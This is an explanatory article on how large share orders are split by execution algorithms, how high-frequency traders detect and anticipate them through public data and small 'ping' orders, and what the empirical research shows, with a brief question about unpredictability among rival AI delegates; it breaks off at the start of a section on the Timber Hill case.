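# Exploiting predictable trading algorithms, hiding from exploitation, and what both suggest about rival AI delegates

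## How large orders are traded, and three ways to be unpredictable

An execution algorithm is a program that splits a large order for shares into small ones and sends them to the market over time. Pension funds, mutual funds and other big investors use these programs because if other traders see a large purchase coming, the price rises before the investor has finished buying. Some trading firms make money by detecting the large order behind the small ones, and the investors' brokers respond by making their programs less predictable. Economists have modelled and measured this contest in some detail, and their work offers evidence about what happens to predictable behaviour when automated agents with opposed interests deal with one another.

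### The order book and price impact

Most share exchanges run a limit order book, a list of all unfilled orders to buy and sell, ranked by price and, at equal prices, by time of arrival. A limit order sets the worst price its sender will accept, and it waits in the book if nobody will trade at that price. A market order has no price limit and trades at once against the best orders in the book. The bid is the highest price a waiting buyer offers, the ask is the lowest price a waiting seller will accept, and the spread is the gap between them. As *Latency and liquidity provision in a limit order book* (2015) explains, a limit order may get a better price than a market order but may never trade.

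An order that is large relative to the order book gets worse prices as it fills. *Empirical Limitations on High Frequency Trading Profitability* (2010) gives an example with Microsoft shares. The lowest ask is $24.069 when someone sends an order to buy 2,000 shares at up to $24.08. The order buys the 1,700 shares offered at or below that price, cheapest first, and the remaining 300 stay in the book as the new bid at $24.08. The lowest ask is now $24.09, so the next buyer pays about two cents more.

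Traders call this movement price impact. Part of it is mechanical, as in the Microsoft example, and part seems to come from other traders seeing the order and adjusting their own. *The Anatomy of Trading Algorithms* (Beason and Wahal, 2020) studies over 300 million small orders sent by one large US broker's algorithms between 2012 and 2016. Aggressively priced orders, such as a purchase at the ask, moved quotes by 2.03 basis points (hundredths of a percent) within ten seconds of submission. Passive orders, which join the queue without taking anything out of the book, still moved quotes by 0.84 basis points. Some of that movement may reflect when the algorithms chose to submit orders, but the result suggests that merely showing an intention to buy costs the buyer money.

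For whole orders the relation between size and impact is surprisingly regular. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, used records of every trading account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2012 to 2019. They treated a run of market orders in the same direction from one trader as a single large order, and found that impact grows with the square root of its size:

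price move ÷ daily volatility = c × √(order size ÷ daily volume)

Daily volatility is the typical size of a day's price change. The constant c averaged 0.842 across stocks. If a share typically moves 2% in a day, an order for 1% of the day's volume shifts its price by about 0.842 × 0.1 × 2%, or 0.17%. An order four times as large shifts it twice as far, by 0.34%. The exponent averaged 0.489 over 2,299 stock samples, which is close to one half, and Sato and Kanazawa attribute nearly all the scatter to sampling error.

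Researchers still disagree about why the square-root law holds. *Order Splitting and Liquidity Replenishment Are Jointly Necessary for the Square-Root Law* (2026) removed one market feature at a time and found that the law broke down substantially only without order splitting or without new orders refilling the book. Refilling also explains much of the appeal of waiting. A buyer who takes everything on offer now pays the high prices deep in the book, while one who takes a little and comes back later may find new sellers near the old price. Split orders still move the price, though, and most of the orders that Sato and Kanazawa measured were already split.

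### Parent orders, child orders and their schedules

The full amount an investor wants to trade is called the parent order, and the smaller pieces sent to the market are child orders. Before software did the splitting, brokers on trading floors broke a client's large order into smaller transactions and kept the total to themselves. In its *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010), the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share markets, described the dilemma that prices move against investors who reveal the full size too early, but the order won't be filled if they do nothing.

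In Beason and Wahal's data, 961 institutions sent 2.3 million parent orders worth $675 billion. The average parent order was worth $287,000, although the median was only $17,000. On average, a parent order ran for 84 minutes, made up 4.8% of the trading in that share while it was active, and produced 126 child orders, of which 38 traded. Fewer than one child order in 200 was a market order. The algorithms mostly posted limit orders, waited, cancelled and tried again.

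The simplest schedule spreads the order evenly over time. An algorithm that does this targets the time-weighted average price (TWAP), and it would buy 10,000 shares over five hours in slices of 2,000 an hour. A second standard schedule targets the volume-weighted average price (VWAP) and makes each slice proportional to the market's expected volume. If the five hours normally account for 30%, 15%, 10%, 15% and 30% of the period's trading, the slices are 3,000, 1,500, 1,000, 1,500 and 3,000 shares.

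Both schedules are easy to predict if followed exactly. Someone who notices two equal purchases an hour apart can guess the time and size of the third. A VWAP schedule varies more, but it follows a volume pattern that every other trader can also estimate. Yang and Zhu (2020), in *Back-Running*, cite evidence that regular slicing raises an order's cost. Beason and Wahal write that the purpose of a trading algorithm is to trade while adding enough noise that the child orders do not fully reveal the parent order.

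The usual measure of that cost is implementation shortfall, the difference between the average price an order gets and the price when the order began. Suppose an investor decides to buy 10,000 shares when the midpoint between bid and ask is $50.00. The algorithm buys 5,000 at $50.02 and 5,000 at $50.08. The average is $50.05, so the shortfall is five cents a share, $500 in all, or 10 basis points. Beason and Wahal found a size-weighted average shortfall of 7.33 basis points. That average covers only the shares that were traded, $388 billion of the $675 billion that investors had ordered, so it leaves out the cost of failing to buy a share that then rises.

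Another type of algorithm tries to minimize the shortfall itself. It varies its pace because trading quickly adds impact, while trading slowly leaves the investor exposed to price changes for longer. Coalition Greenwich, a market-research firm, reported that these algorithms handled 20% of US algorithmic volume in 2020. They were among the three most popular types, along with VWAP and algorithms that trade only in venues that don't display orders publicly. TWAP was not in the top three, although brokers commonly offer it.

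### Order anticipation and front-running

The firms trying to exploit execution algorithms are often high-frequency traders (HFTs), which trade for their own account at very high speed and hold positions briefly. The SEC noted in 2010 that the term had no clear definition, but listed traits usually associated with it, including very fast computers placed next to the exchange's own, large numbers of quickly cancelled orders, and few or no positions left open overnight. An execution algorithm may also be fast and cancel most of its orders, but it works for an investor who wants the shares. SEC staff (2014) wrote that these large-order algorithms should not count as high-frequency trading.

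Much of HFTs' business is market making, which means standing ready to buy at the bid and sell at the ask. The 2010 release treated this separately from order anticipation. In order anticipation, as the SEC described it, a firm tries to detect a large buyer and buy ahead of it, hoping to gain from the price rise that the large order will cause. The firm may then sell its shares to that same buyer. If the price falls instead, the firm can still sell to the large buyer and limit its loss, an advantage the SEC called a free option. With a large seller, the trades are reversed.

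The definition covers any means of detection that "does not involve violation of a duty, misappropriation of information, or other misconduct". The release gave two examples: software that recognises patterns in public information, and small "pinging" orders sent to various venues to find out whether a large order is waiting there. It also distinguished order anticipation from an ordinary search for a trading partner. An investor who wants to sell looks for a buyer, and both gain from the trade. An anticipator has little preference between finding a buyer and finding a seller, because it will first trade in the same direction as whoever it finds.

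Whether trading ahead of a large order is illegal front-running depends on how the trader learned of the order. *5270. Front Running of Block Transactions*, a rule from the US brokerage regulator FINRA, forbids brokers to trade on material non-public information about an imminent block transaction, generally one of 10,000 shares or more. The rule still applies when the block is carried out in small portions, if the whole could have a material effect on the market. A broker who receives a client's parent order and buys for the firm's own account before sending out the child orders is therefore front-running. A stranger who sees the first few child orders trade on the public feed, infers the rest and buys the same shares a second later is anticipating the order, though the investor may lose just as much.

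Popular usage blurs this distinction. Adrian's *Informational Inequality*, a law-school note written after Michael Lewis's book *Flash Boys* had made high-frequency trading notorious, defines front-running as using knowledge of a large incoming order to take a favourable position. It applies the word to pattern recognition and pinging. The SEC banned nothing in its own text, but asked for public comment on whether order anticipation seriously harms institutional investors and whether high-speed tools had made it more common or less profitable.

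### Why a predictable trader pays more

Because anticipation is legal, an investor who wants to avoid it has to trade in a way that is harder for rivals to predict. In game theory, a player can do this by replacing a pure strategy, which fixes the action, with a mixed strategy, which fixes only the probability of each action and leaves the choice to a random draw.

Suppose a trader must buy either early or late in the day, and a rival guesses which. If the rival guesses right, the trader loses 10 when buying early and 5 when buying late. A wrong guess costs the trader nothing. (The numbers are invented.)

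| Trader's cost | Rival guesses early | Rival guesses late |
|---|---|---|
| Trader buys early | 10 | 0 |
| Trader buys late | 0 | 5 |

A trader with a fixed habit should expect the rival to learn it. Once the rival has learned it, always buying early costs 10 and always buying late costs 5, so buying late is the better of the two habits.

If the trader buys early with probability p, the average cost is 10p when the rival guesses early and 5(1 − p) when the rival guesses late. A rival who knows p will choose the guess that costs the trader more, so the trader wants to make the larger of the two costs as small as possible. The first cost rises with p and the second falls, so the larger is smallest when they are equal. Setting 10p = 5(1 − p) gives p = 1/3, and either guess then costs the trader 10/3, or about 3.33, on average.

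A trader who tosses a fair coin to decide between buying early and late loses 5 on average to a rival who always guesses early, which is no better than always buying late. To do better, the trader has to buy late more often than early, because being caught late costs less. A rival who guesses early one time in three makes the trader lose 3.33 on average whatever the trader does, so neither side can improve on that figure against a competent opponent. On any single day the trader still loses 10, 5 or nothing.

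Real markets have more than two players, and rivals seldom have perfect information about an order. Yang and Zhu still reach a similar result in a full market model. When rivals can observe past orders precisely enough, the investor does best by adding some random noise to its own orders.

### Randomisation, concealment and opacity of the rule

Drawing lots is only one way to defeat a guess, and the game helps to keep it apart from two others.

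Randomisation means choosing an action by chance, so that even a rival who knows the rule cannot predict the choice. The trader in the example could publish the rule, including the one-in-three odds, and the average cost would stay at 3.33. But if the rival saw the result of each draw before guessing, the rival would be right every time. The cost would then be 10 on a third of days and 5 on the rest, an average of 6.67, which is worse than always buying late.

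Concealment means hiding actions already taken, or orders already placed, from a rival. About a quarter of the child orders in Beason and Wahal's sample were concealed, either hidden on exchanges or posted to dark pools, which are trading venues that do not publish their orders. A concealed order does not have to be random. A TWAP algorithm could buy 2,000 shares every hour on the hour and stay safe as long as nobody could see the purchases or link them to each other.

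Opacity of the rule means that a rival does not know the trader's decision rule, including its probabilities. A trader who always buys late pays nothing while the rival wrongly expects early buying, but pays 5 from the day the rival finds out. Brokers guard their designs, and the firm that supplied Beason and Wahal's data did not let them say which algorithm was which. But they also report that each type of algorithm looks much the same across brokers, so secrecy probably does little to protect the standard products.

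In practice a trading firm may use all three methods at once, and they can look alike from outside, but disclosure affects them differently. Publishing the rule ends opacity but leaves randomisation intact. If the firm opens its record of orders, it loses concealment, but tomorrow's random draw is still unknown. Anyone who reads a published random rule can also narrow down what the trader will do. In the example, they know that the trader will buy early or late and will never sell, while an outsider who cannot see the rule doesn't know even that.

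That difference also matters outside share trading. An AI delegate is an AI system that faithfully pursues the aims of its principal, the person, company or state it acts for. The definition includes faithfulness because the concern here is unpredictability that serves the principal, as it serves an investor whose algorithm varies its orders. If rivals can profit by predicting what such delegates will do, would delegates acting for rival companies or states also become harder to predict, and by which of these means? Would that weaken the transparency on which cooperation and deterrence depend?

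## Inferring a large order from public trades

A firm that wants to trade ahead of a large order must first pick it out from everyone else's orders. The public feed gives the price, size and time of each trade but doesn't identify the traders. The firm can usually tell which side initiated a trade, and counts trades at the ask as purchases and trades at the bid as sales. It then looks for trades that seem to come from the same large order.

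### What gives an order away

The most basic clue is direction. An investor building a position keeps buying, whereas a market maker buys and sells in roughly equal amounts. *High-Frequency Trading around Large Institutional Orders* (van Kervel and Menkveld, 2017) measures this difference in Swedish shares by dividing the gap between a trader's purchases and sales in a share by their total, so that 0 means equal buying and selling and 1 means trading in one direction only. Four large institutions scored 0.99 over a day and 0.83 over a month, while high-frequency traders scored 0.084 over a day.

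Because big investors trade this way for hours, purchases tend to follow purchases in the public record. *Why is the estimation of metaorder impact with public market data so challenging?* (2025) suggests how this can mislead a statistical model ("metaorder" is another word for a parent order). A model fitted to public trades will predict that one purchase tends to bring more, as though other traders were responding to it. But if the later purchases are mostly slices of a parent order that was already planned, an extra purchase by a newcomer won't cause them. This makes it harder to forecast what a new order will cost. It matters less to an anticipator, which mainly wants to know whether more buying is coming.

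An observer can also link child orders by their repeated sizes or regular timing, as when a program always buys 500 shares or always buys on the minute. Different programs also tend to trade at the same times. In *Are high-frequency traders anticipating the order flow?*, Aquilina and Ysusi (2016), economists at the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, examined trading in 120 UK shares over 2013. Trading jumped at several hours and half-hours, which could reflect news releases or the way people design algorithms. Orders also bunched just after the start of each second. The HFTs' surge came slightly before that of slower firms, but they calculated the two patterns separately, so the surges may not have happened in the same seconds.

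Another clue is a set of orders reaching several exchanges at nearly the same time. A buyer who wants more shares than one exchange offers sends orders to others as well. Aquilina and Ysusi studied firms that neither trade at high speed nor provide market access to those that do. When such a firm's orders reached different exchanges within a second of each other, about 80% arrived within four milliseconds and 35% in the same millisecond. Some firms' orders regularly arrived several milliseconds apart. A fast enough observer could in principle see the first order trade, then withdraw its own offers on other exchanges or buy the shares other traders were offering there before the remaining orders arrived.

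### A worked example

Suppose a program buys 500 shares every 60 seconds. Unrelated traders also buy 500 shares now and then, and the chance that such a purchase falls in any given second is 0.05. (The numbers are invented.) An observer watches for five minutes and finds a 500-share purchase at 17 seconds past the minute every time. The chance that unrelated traders would produce all five is

0.05⁵ = 0.0000003125

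or about 3 in 10 million.

That figure overstates the evidence, because the observer didn't know beforehand to watch the 17th second. There are 60 possible starting seconds, and a firm looking for opportunities might scan 2,000 stocks at once, which makes 120,000 chances for a false alarm. Multiplying gives an expected 0.0375 false alarms per five-minute scan. A trading day of six and a half hours holds 78 such scans, so the firm should expect about three false alarms a day.

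It can remove most false alarms by waiting one more minute. The real program will buy again at 17 seconds past the minute, while a coincidental pattern has only a one-in-twenty chance of continuing. That leaves about one false alarm every seven trading days. But by the sixth purchase, a program buying 10,000 shares in all has already bought 3,000, which leaves only 7,000 to trade ahead of. Whether to wait depends partly on how common such programs are. If thirty of them run each day, about ten alarms in eleven are genuine after only five purchases, which may be good enough for a firm that makes many small bets.

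If the program instead buys at a random second within each minute, the rhythm disappears, and the test above will find it no more often than chance would. But the program still buys 500 shares a minute and sells none. If unrelated sales of 500 shares are as common as unrelated purchases, unrelated traders will make about 180 of each in an hour. The program adds 60 purchases, making 240 purchases against 180 sales. If the unrelated trades are independent of each other, the gap between their purchases and sales has a standard deviation of about 18.5, so a gap of 60 or more in favour of buying would arise by chance only about 6 times in 10,000.

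Across 2,000 stocks, that still produces about one false alarm an hour. To make a false alarm as unlikely as it was after five regular purchases, the observer has to wait about 97 minutes instead of five. Random timing therefore makes detection take nearly twenty times as long in this example, but the observer would still detect a very large order.

The imbalance would take longer to detect in a real market. Other investors also split their orders, so large gaps between buying and selling occur more often than they would if trades were independent. The observer would also count some of the program's purchases as sales, because some child orders wait in the book until a seller accepts them. In van Kervel and Menkveld's sample, only about 41% of the institutions' trading came from orders that executed immediately.

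An observer can make up for some of this by also watching the waiting orders. In *High-Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades*, Korajczyk and Murphy (2018) tested several public clues against Canadian records of when large trades were under way. Past price changes, the imbalance between purchases and sales, and the imbalance between waiting bids and offers all strongly predicted a large trade. High-frequency traders' holdings also tended to move in the direction that these variables predicted. Korajczyk and Murphy call this evidence suggestive because they couldn't see what the traders' programs calculated.

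### Three predictions about what HFTs do

A firm that suspects a large buyer is in the market can sell to that buyer or buy alongside it. Three economic theories try to explain which the firm will do, and each implies a different pattern of trades and prices.

In Grossman and Miller's 1988 model, a market maker sells to the investor and takes on a position it doesn't want. The price rises while the order runs because the market maker needs compensation for the risk of holding that position. The market maker later buys the shares back and the price returns to where it was, so the investor has paid extra to trade immediately.

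Brunnermeier and Pedersen's *Predatory Trading* (2005) models an investor who is forced to trade and rivals who know it. If the investor must buy, the rivals also buy at first, which pushes the price up faster. They then sell to the investor at the inflated price. The order reflected no news about the company, so the price falls back once the buying ends.

In Yang and Zhu's model, back-running begins more slowly because the HFT needs time to learn that the order exists. The investor here has private information that the share is worth more than its price. The HFT can still profit after joining the buying late, because the price has further to rise and will stay up after the order ends.

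| | What HFTs do while an investor buys | Price after the order ends |
|---|---|---|
| Market making | Sell, and buy back later | Falls back |
| Predatory trading | Buy early, and sell before the end | Falls back |
| Back-running | Buy late, after a period of learning | Stays up |

Buying early identifies an HFT as a predator. Late buying is harder to interpret, because a market maker that sold shares in the morning may simply be replacing them in the afternoon. The test is whether the HFT stops buying once its net position is back to zero or goes on to build a holding. The later price matters because, if the order has no information behind it, an HFT that joins late would be left with shares just as their price was about to fall.

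### Swedish orders over hours and days

Van Kervel and Menkveld could check these predictions because Nasdaq Stockholm published, at the end of each day, which member firms had traded with each other. That let them follow ten large HFTs by name. Two mutual funds, a sovereign wealth fund and a pension fund supplied their trading records for January 2011 to March 2013. The researchers combined each institution's trades in a share into parent orders. There were 5,136 of these, worth $2.2 million on average and lasting a little over four hours.

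When an institution started buying, the HFTs sold. Their net sales reached an average of about $20,000 at some point in the first seven hours. If the order was still running after that, they bought back what they had sold and built a holding that levelled off at around $300,000 after 20 trading hours. They did the reverse when an institution was selling, although their early buying was weaker. A Stockholm trading day lasts eight and a half hours, so an order had to run for most of a day before the HFTs began trading in the same direction. About 500 of the 3,151 buy orders and about 200 of the 1,985 sell orders lasted long enough to show the effect clearly.

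So HFTs seem to make markets in the early hours of an order and back-run it in the later ones. Van Kervel and Menkveld also looked for HFTs taking positions in the hour before an institution's first trade and found nothing significant, which counts against early predation. Price changes support the same reading. The average order moved the price by 8.5 basis points, of which 5.7 remained a day after the order ended. The lasting change was about 9 basis points larger for each standard deviation of extra HFT trading in the institution's direction. These results don't rule out predatory trading elsewhere, because the sample did not include highly leveraged funds, which are more likely to face forced sales.

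HFTs and institutions may both have been reacting to something else, such as a rising price. To check, van Kervel and Menkveld matched each order with another period in the same share, when volume, returns, volatility and the balance of buying and selling were similar but none of the four institutions was trading. In those periods the HFTs still traded against the price move, but in the periods matched to buy orders they did not go on to build a large holding in the direction of the move. The comparison was less clear for sell orders.

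After the HFTs switched sides, the institutions cut their trading volume by about half. Van Kervel and Menkveld take this as a sign that investors know when someone has detected them. That seems plausible, but they dated detection to the moment the HFTs' net position last crossed zero. An institution that slowed down around then for other reasons would look the same.

One standard deviation more HFT trading in the same direction as the investor was associated with $4,480 of extra cost to the investor, about the total cost of an average order, but only $850 more gross profit for the HFTs. If the whole effect were a transfer from investors to HFTs, the two amounts should be much closer.

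The gap has several possible explanations. Bank trading desks and hedge funds may have been buying too, and the data couldn't separate them from ordinary investors. The HFTs also traded on other exchanges, which had about a third of the market. The causation may also partly run the other way, because an order that moves the price a lot is both expensive for the investor and easier to notice. Van Kervel and Menkveld don't claim that HFTs caused the extra cost, and the $4,480 shouldn't be read as the price of being predictable.

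### A fee on messages in Canada

Korajczyk and Murphy studied a rule change that came closer to an experiment. On 1 April 2012, Canada's dealer regulator began charging trading firms for the messages they sent to exchanges as well as for their trades. This hardly affected institutions, which send few messages per trade. HFTs, which constantly submit and cancel orders, cut both submissions and cancellations by more than a fifth. If cheap, frequent revisions had been making large orders more expensive to execute, that cost should have fallen.

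The regulator gave Korajczyk and Murphy about 60 billion records with a masked identity for every trader. They defined a large trade as at least $100,000 of buying or selling by one identity in one direction, and found about 1.2 million of them between January 2012 and June 2013. In the six months around the fee change, the part of the cost that grows with size fell by about 15%. The fixed part, which reflects the spread, rose by 3 basis points. Their estimates imply that

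change in cost, in basis points = 3.0 − 0.98 × ln(trade size ÷ $100,000)

where ln is the natural logarithm. A $500,000 trade became about 1.4 basis points dearer and a $5 million trade about 0.8 cheaper. The two effects cancel at roughly $2.1 million. Only 7% of the large trades were bigger than that, but they made up about 45% of the volume.

The fee took effect for everyone on the same day, so there was no unaffected group for comparison, and the market might have changed for other reasons. To address this, Korajczyk and Murphy ranked institutions by how well their earlier trades had done. The size-related cost fell by about 28% for the top third, presumably the best informed, and by 10% for the middle third, with no significant change for the bottom third. If the whole market had become calmer, all three groups should have benefited. The pattern fits back-running, in which informed investors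 have the most to lose from being detected. It also suggests why an uninformed investor might prefer to be recognised, and there is evidence that trades can be cheaper when announced.

Still, the fee made revising any order more expensive, and an HFT can hurt a large buyer without buying ahead of it. Korajczyk and Murphy point to models by Aït-Sahalia and Sağlam in which a fast market maker gets a signal about whether the next slow trader will buy or sell, and how impatient that trader is. The market maker then cancels its offer and posts a worse one before the slow order arrives. A study looking for purchases ahead of the investor would miss this inference from the flow of orders.

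Ordinary inventory management can have a similar effect. A market maker who has just sold shares to an institution wants to replace them, so it ends up competing with its own customer. In Korajczyk and Murphy's data, HFTs normally reversed 21.6% of a modest position within 15 minutes, but 32.4% when a large trade was under way. They attribute the difference, a third of the higher figure, to information inferred from the trade. That share is uncertain, because a dealer has reason to restock faster when a large buyer keeps depleting its inventory, even if it has no view on what the buyer will do next.

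### Seconds and milliseconds

Seven hours is a long time for high-frequency traders, and other researchers have looked for anticipation over shorter periods. Hirschey's *Do High-Frequency Traders Anticipate Buying and Selling Pressure?* uses Nasdaq trades from 2009 to compare HFTs' net buying in each second with other traders' net buying afterwards. It counts only HFT trades that took a waiting order. When HFTs bought a net 100 shares, other traders bought about 13 more shares, net, over the next 30 seconds. The paper roughly estimates that investors' price impact was 14% higher as a result.

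Aquilina and Ysusi ran the same kind of test on the London Stock Exchange, BATS and Chi-X, which together handled about 85% of UK exchange trading in these shares. The shares that HFTs bought most heavily kept rising for the next 30 seconds, and slower firms kept buying them. HFTs also traded more before big trades than before small ones. When a slower firm traded with an HFT, that HFT had initiated on average about 4% of the previous ten trades if the slower firm's trade was small or medium-sized, and about 8% if it was among the largest. But a firm that reacts to news faster than its rivals would produce the same patterns, and Aquilina and Ysusi say they cannot tell whether the HFTs were doing that or anticipating orders. The effect was also weaker than the one Hirschey found, perhaps because the UK market works differently or because investors had learned to hide their orders better by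 2013.

Aquilina and Ysusi found no sign of systematic anticipation by HFTs on the scale of milliseconds. *Flash Boys* had popularised the best-known accusation against HFTs, that they see an order trade on one exchange and race it to the next. Aquilina and Ysusi took pairs of orders that one slower firm had sent to different exchanges and checked whether, between the two arrivals, an HFT withdrew or changed its quotes or traded in the same direction. An HFT did so in fewer than 2% of cases when the orders arrived in the same millisecond, and in fewer than 6.5% when they arrived one millisecond apart. Some of these cases would be coincidence, since HFTs change their quotes all the time, and the rates were not statistically different from those for unconnected orders.

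The exchanges' clocks could disagree by up to a millisecond, which makes the closest cases uncertain, and this part of the study covered only four weeks. The findings also may not carry over to the United States. The UK exchanges' computers are within a few miles of each other, so a racing HFT has little time to gain. The rules also differ, which matters more for predictability. US regulation generally stops an exchange from filling an order at a worse price than another exchange is displaying, which makes the order's next destination easier to guess. British brokers had more freedom to choose where to send an order. Aquilina and Ysusi suspect that this made them harder to anticipate, in which case American investors were predictable partly because of a public rule they hadn't chosen.

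Sağlam links regular timing of institutional child orders to higher execution costs, as one would expect from the example of the program that bought 500 shares every minute. The other studies offer less direct evidence on regularity because they mainly compare orders by size, duration or information, and a long order may attract HFTs even if its timing is irregular.

### Orders with and without names

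The trades in these studies took place between 2009 and 2013, and both sides have had years to adapt since. The Swedish source has also become less useful, because Nasdaq made the naming of trading firms voluntary in March 2014 and many HFTs stopped reporting.

More recent research shows how much the inference depends on knowing who made each trade. *Strict universality of the square-root law in price impact across stocks* (2024) uses Tokyo Stock Exchange records that identify each trader and, like Sato and Kanazawa's study, counts a trader's run of market orders in one direction as a single parent order. If a trader buys 10, 10, 1 and 5 shares, sells 3, 2 and 1, and then buys 100, this counts as three parent orders: 26 shares bought, 6 sold and 100 bought. The method can wrongly merge two separate decisions to buy on the same day, but anyone with the records can apply it.

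Without the names, those eight orders would be scattered among thousands of others. *Generating realistic metaorders from public data* (2025) calls it "all but impossible" to accurately identify real parent orders in the public flow, and instead builds artificial ones by grouping public trades. Like real orders, the artificial ones have an impact that grows with the square root of their size, move the price more slowly as they proceed, and are followed by a partial reversal. This helps researchers who can't get private data, but it also means an observer can't conclude that a group of trades came from one investor just because it has the price effect of a large order.

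Researchers now widely use machine learning to simulate order books and study price impact. Its more flexible models may find patterns that a simple count would miss, but the public data still doesn't include traders' names.

An anticipator needs much less information than researchers do, however. It has to be right about which way the price will move in the next half-hour somewhat more often than the price already implies, over enough trades to cover its losses when it is wrong. It doesn't have to know which trades belong to whom, how large the parent order is or who sent it. Korajczyk and Murphy's public variables suggest that such predictions are possible. An observer who remains unsure can also send small test orders to see whether anything trades with them.

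## Probing and misleading a rival algorithm

A firm that suspects a large order is present can test this by placing a small order and watching the response. The test costs little and may settle the question when an hour of watching the market would not. Once the firm knows how another firm's program reacts to trades, it can also provoke the reaction deliberately and profit from it.

### What a ping reveals

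Pings are often fill-or-kill orders, which either trade in full at once or are canceled. Suppose the displayed bid for a share is $20.00, the displayed ask is $20.02, and a firm sends a fill-or-kill order to buy 100 shares at $20.01. Nobody is publicly offering shares at that price. If the order trades anyway, the firm has found a hidden seller willing to sell at least 100 shares at $20.01, but it doesn't know whether that seller has another 50,000.

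More pings can help to answer that. Assume that one hidden seller in five is large and the others have only 100 shares each. Assume also that once a small seller's shares are gone, there is a 10% chance that another small seller has turned up by the next ping. (The numbers are invented.) After one trade, the chance that the seller is large is 20%. After two trades it is

0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 71%

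and after three it is 96%.

By then the firm owns 300 shares and has good reason to think the price will fall. If it falls by five cents, the firm loses $15 on those shares. But if the firm first sells 5,000 borrowed shares near the current price and buys them back five cents lower, it makes $250 before trading costs. Usually the second ping will find nothing, and the firm will be left with 100 unwanted shares, which costs it little.

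A ping that doesn't trade is weaker evidence, because a hidden seller may be holding out for a better price, waiting at another venue, or refusing trades as small as 100 shares.

### Losing money on small orders

Public data can't show whether trading firms pay for information in this way, because it doesn't identify who made the tests or the trades that follow. *Exploratory Trading* (Clark-Joseph, 2012) used records from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator, that identified each account. The records covered trading from 17 September to 1 November 2010 in the E-mini S&P 500, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. Clark-Joseph classed 30 accounts as HFTs because they traded heavily without ever building up large positions. They were fewer than 0.1% of all accounts but took part in 46.7% of the trading.

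The puzzle was how HFTs could profit from aggressive orders, which trade at once against waiting ones. The spread in this market was almost always $12.50 per contract, the smallest the exchange allowed. An aggressive buyer pays half of that above the midpoint, plus a small fee, so the price has to rise by about $6.40 before the trade makes money. After aggressive orders from traders who weren't HFTs, the price moved only $3.19 in their favour on average. For eight of the HFTs, the move was larger than $6.40, averaging $7.65, and they also did better than other traders at the same times of day.

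All eight firms lost money on their smallest aggressive orders. After orders for a single contract, the price moved about $3.80 in their favour, compared with about $7.70 after larger ones. Orders for 20 contracts or fewer made up 61% of their aggressive orders but less than 5% of the volume. These small orders cost each firm about $7,150 a day, or 7% of its average daily profit.

A firm might accept such losses to get rid of contracts it no longer wanted. Clark-Joseph therefore looked separately at orders that moved a firm further from a zero position, which can't have had that purpose. The smallest of these orders also lost money.

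Clark-Joseph argues that the firms were paying to learn how other traders would respond. In this market it is easy to predict whether the next aggressive order will be a purchase or a sale, because it goes the same way as the last one about 75% of the time. It is much harder to predict whether a run of purchases will move the price. Sometimes new sellers replace the contracts that buyers take and the price stays the same, and sometimes the remaining sellers withdraw and it rises. The order book looks the same in both cases until somebody trades. The firms therefore used these tests to measure how the whole book reacts, whereas traders use a ping to find one hidden order.

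A simple model shows when such a test is worthwhile. Suppose each contract costs α to trade, measured in the smallest price steps. Sellers are in a mood to withdraw with probability u, and predictable buying is on its way with probability v. (Predictable selling works the same way in reverse, and v covers both.) If both conditions hold, the price moves by one step, and the firm can trade up to N contracts ahead of it. The expected gain from first buying one contract as a test is

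N × v × u × (1 − α) − α

The first part is the profit on the main trade multiplied by the chance that it goes ahead, and the last α is the cost of the test.

Suppose α = 0.6, u = 0.2 and v = 0.5, which are also invented values. A firm that buys whenever it sees demand coming pays 0.6 per contract for an average gain of 0.2, so it loses money. A firm that tests first and can trade 100 contracts expects to gain 3.4 price steps, or $42.50. If it can trade only 10 contracts, it expects to lose 0.2 steps. It breaks even at 15 contracts, so smaller traders have no reason to run the test.

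Everyone in the market can see a small order and what happens after it, but the sender learns more because it knows why it traded. When a stranger buys a contract and several sellers then withdraw, the buyer and sellers may all be reacting to the same news, so an observer learns little about how sellers respond to purchases. A firm that bought only as a test knows that news didn't prompt its own order. Clark-Joseph compares the firm to a driver who has just pulled out of a parking space. If the first traffic light turns green as she arrives, she has better evidence than a pedestrian would that the light responds to cars.

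If that idea is right, the response to a firm's own small order should help to explain what the firm earns on its next larger orders, beyond what the response to the last small order from anyone would explain. It shouldn't help much to explain other traders' earnings. Clark-Joseph found both. The eight firms also placed orders 12 to 16% larger for the same publicly predictable price change when their last test had come out favourably.

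The earnings that Clark-Joseph could trace directly to the tests covered a third of the losses on one-contract orders and only about 5% of the losses on all orders of up to 20 contracts. But this calculation leaves out the bad trades that firms avoided because of the tests. In a simulation that included them, the gains exceeded the cost of the tests by about 15%, or by more than a third with a stricter trading rule. The simulation pooled test results from all eight firms, though, which no single firm could have done. So there is good evidence that the small orders produced private information, but weaker evidence that the information was worth its cost. Clark-Joseph also warns that share markets may lack the predictable demand that makes these tests useful in the E-mini.

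### Scopino's case against pinging

The SEC had listed pinging as a way of anticipating orders without misconduct. Scopino (2015), a CFTC lawyer writing in a personal capacity, took a harsher view of pinging in futures markets in *The (Questionable) Legality of High-Speed "Pinging" and "Front Running"*. He compares ping orders to sonar. Once they have located a large trade, the high-frequency trader buys up the available contracts and sells them to the investor at a worse price.

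Scopino argues that high-speed pinging violates at least four provisions of the Commodity Exchange Act, the main US law on futures trading, according to CAIA's *A Basis for Pursuing the Pursuers?* According to the law firm Orrick, he argues, among other things, that pinging breaks the bans on spoofing and wash trading. Spoofing is placing orders while intending to cancel them before they trade, and wash trading is making trades that leave the trader's real position unchanged.

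Neither description fits a ping very well. The sender of a fill-or-kill order expects it to be cancelled most of the time but hopes for a trade, because a trade reveals the hidden order. Once the ping trades, the sender holds a real position that can lose money, as the eight firms in Clark-Joseph's sample regularly did. Scopino's case is stronger if legality depends on why someone trades, since the sender plainly cares more about the information than about the contract.

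The main objection to such a broad reading is that firms that can't tell what a vague law forbids would give up some rational strategies that make market making cheaper, and all investors would then pay more to trade. *The Clayton Rule on Speed*, from the derivatives trade publication FOW, raises this objection and cites Scopino's article as a sign of how many strategies regulators might come to treat as crimes. The worry is reasonable because a market maker also needs to know how the order book responds to a trade, and an outsider would struggle to tell a small order sent for that reason from one sent to find a large investor.

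### The Timber Hill case

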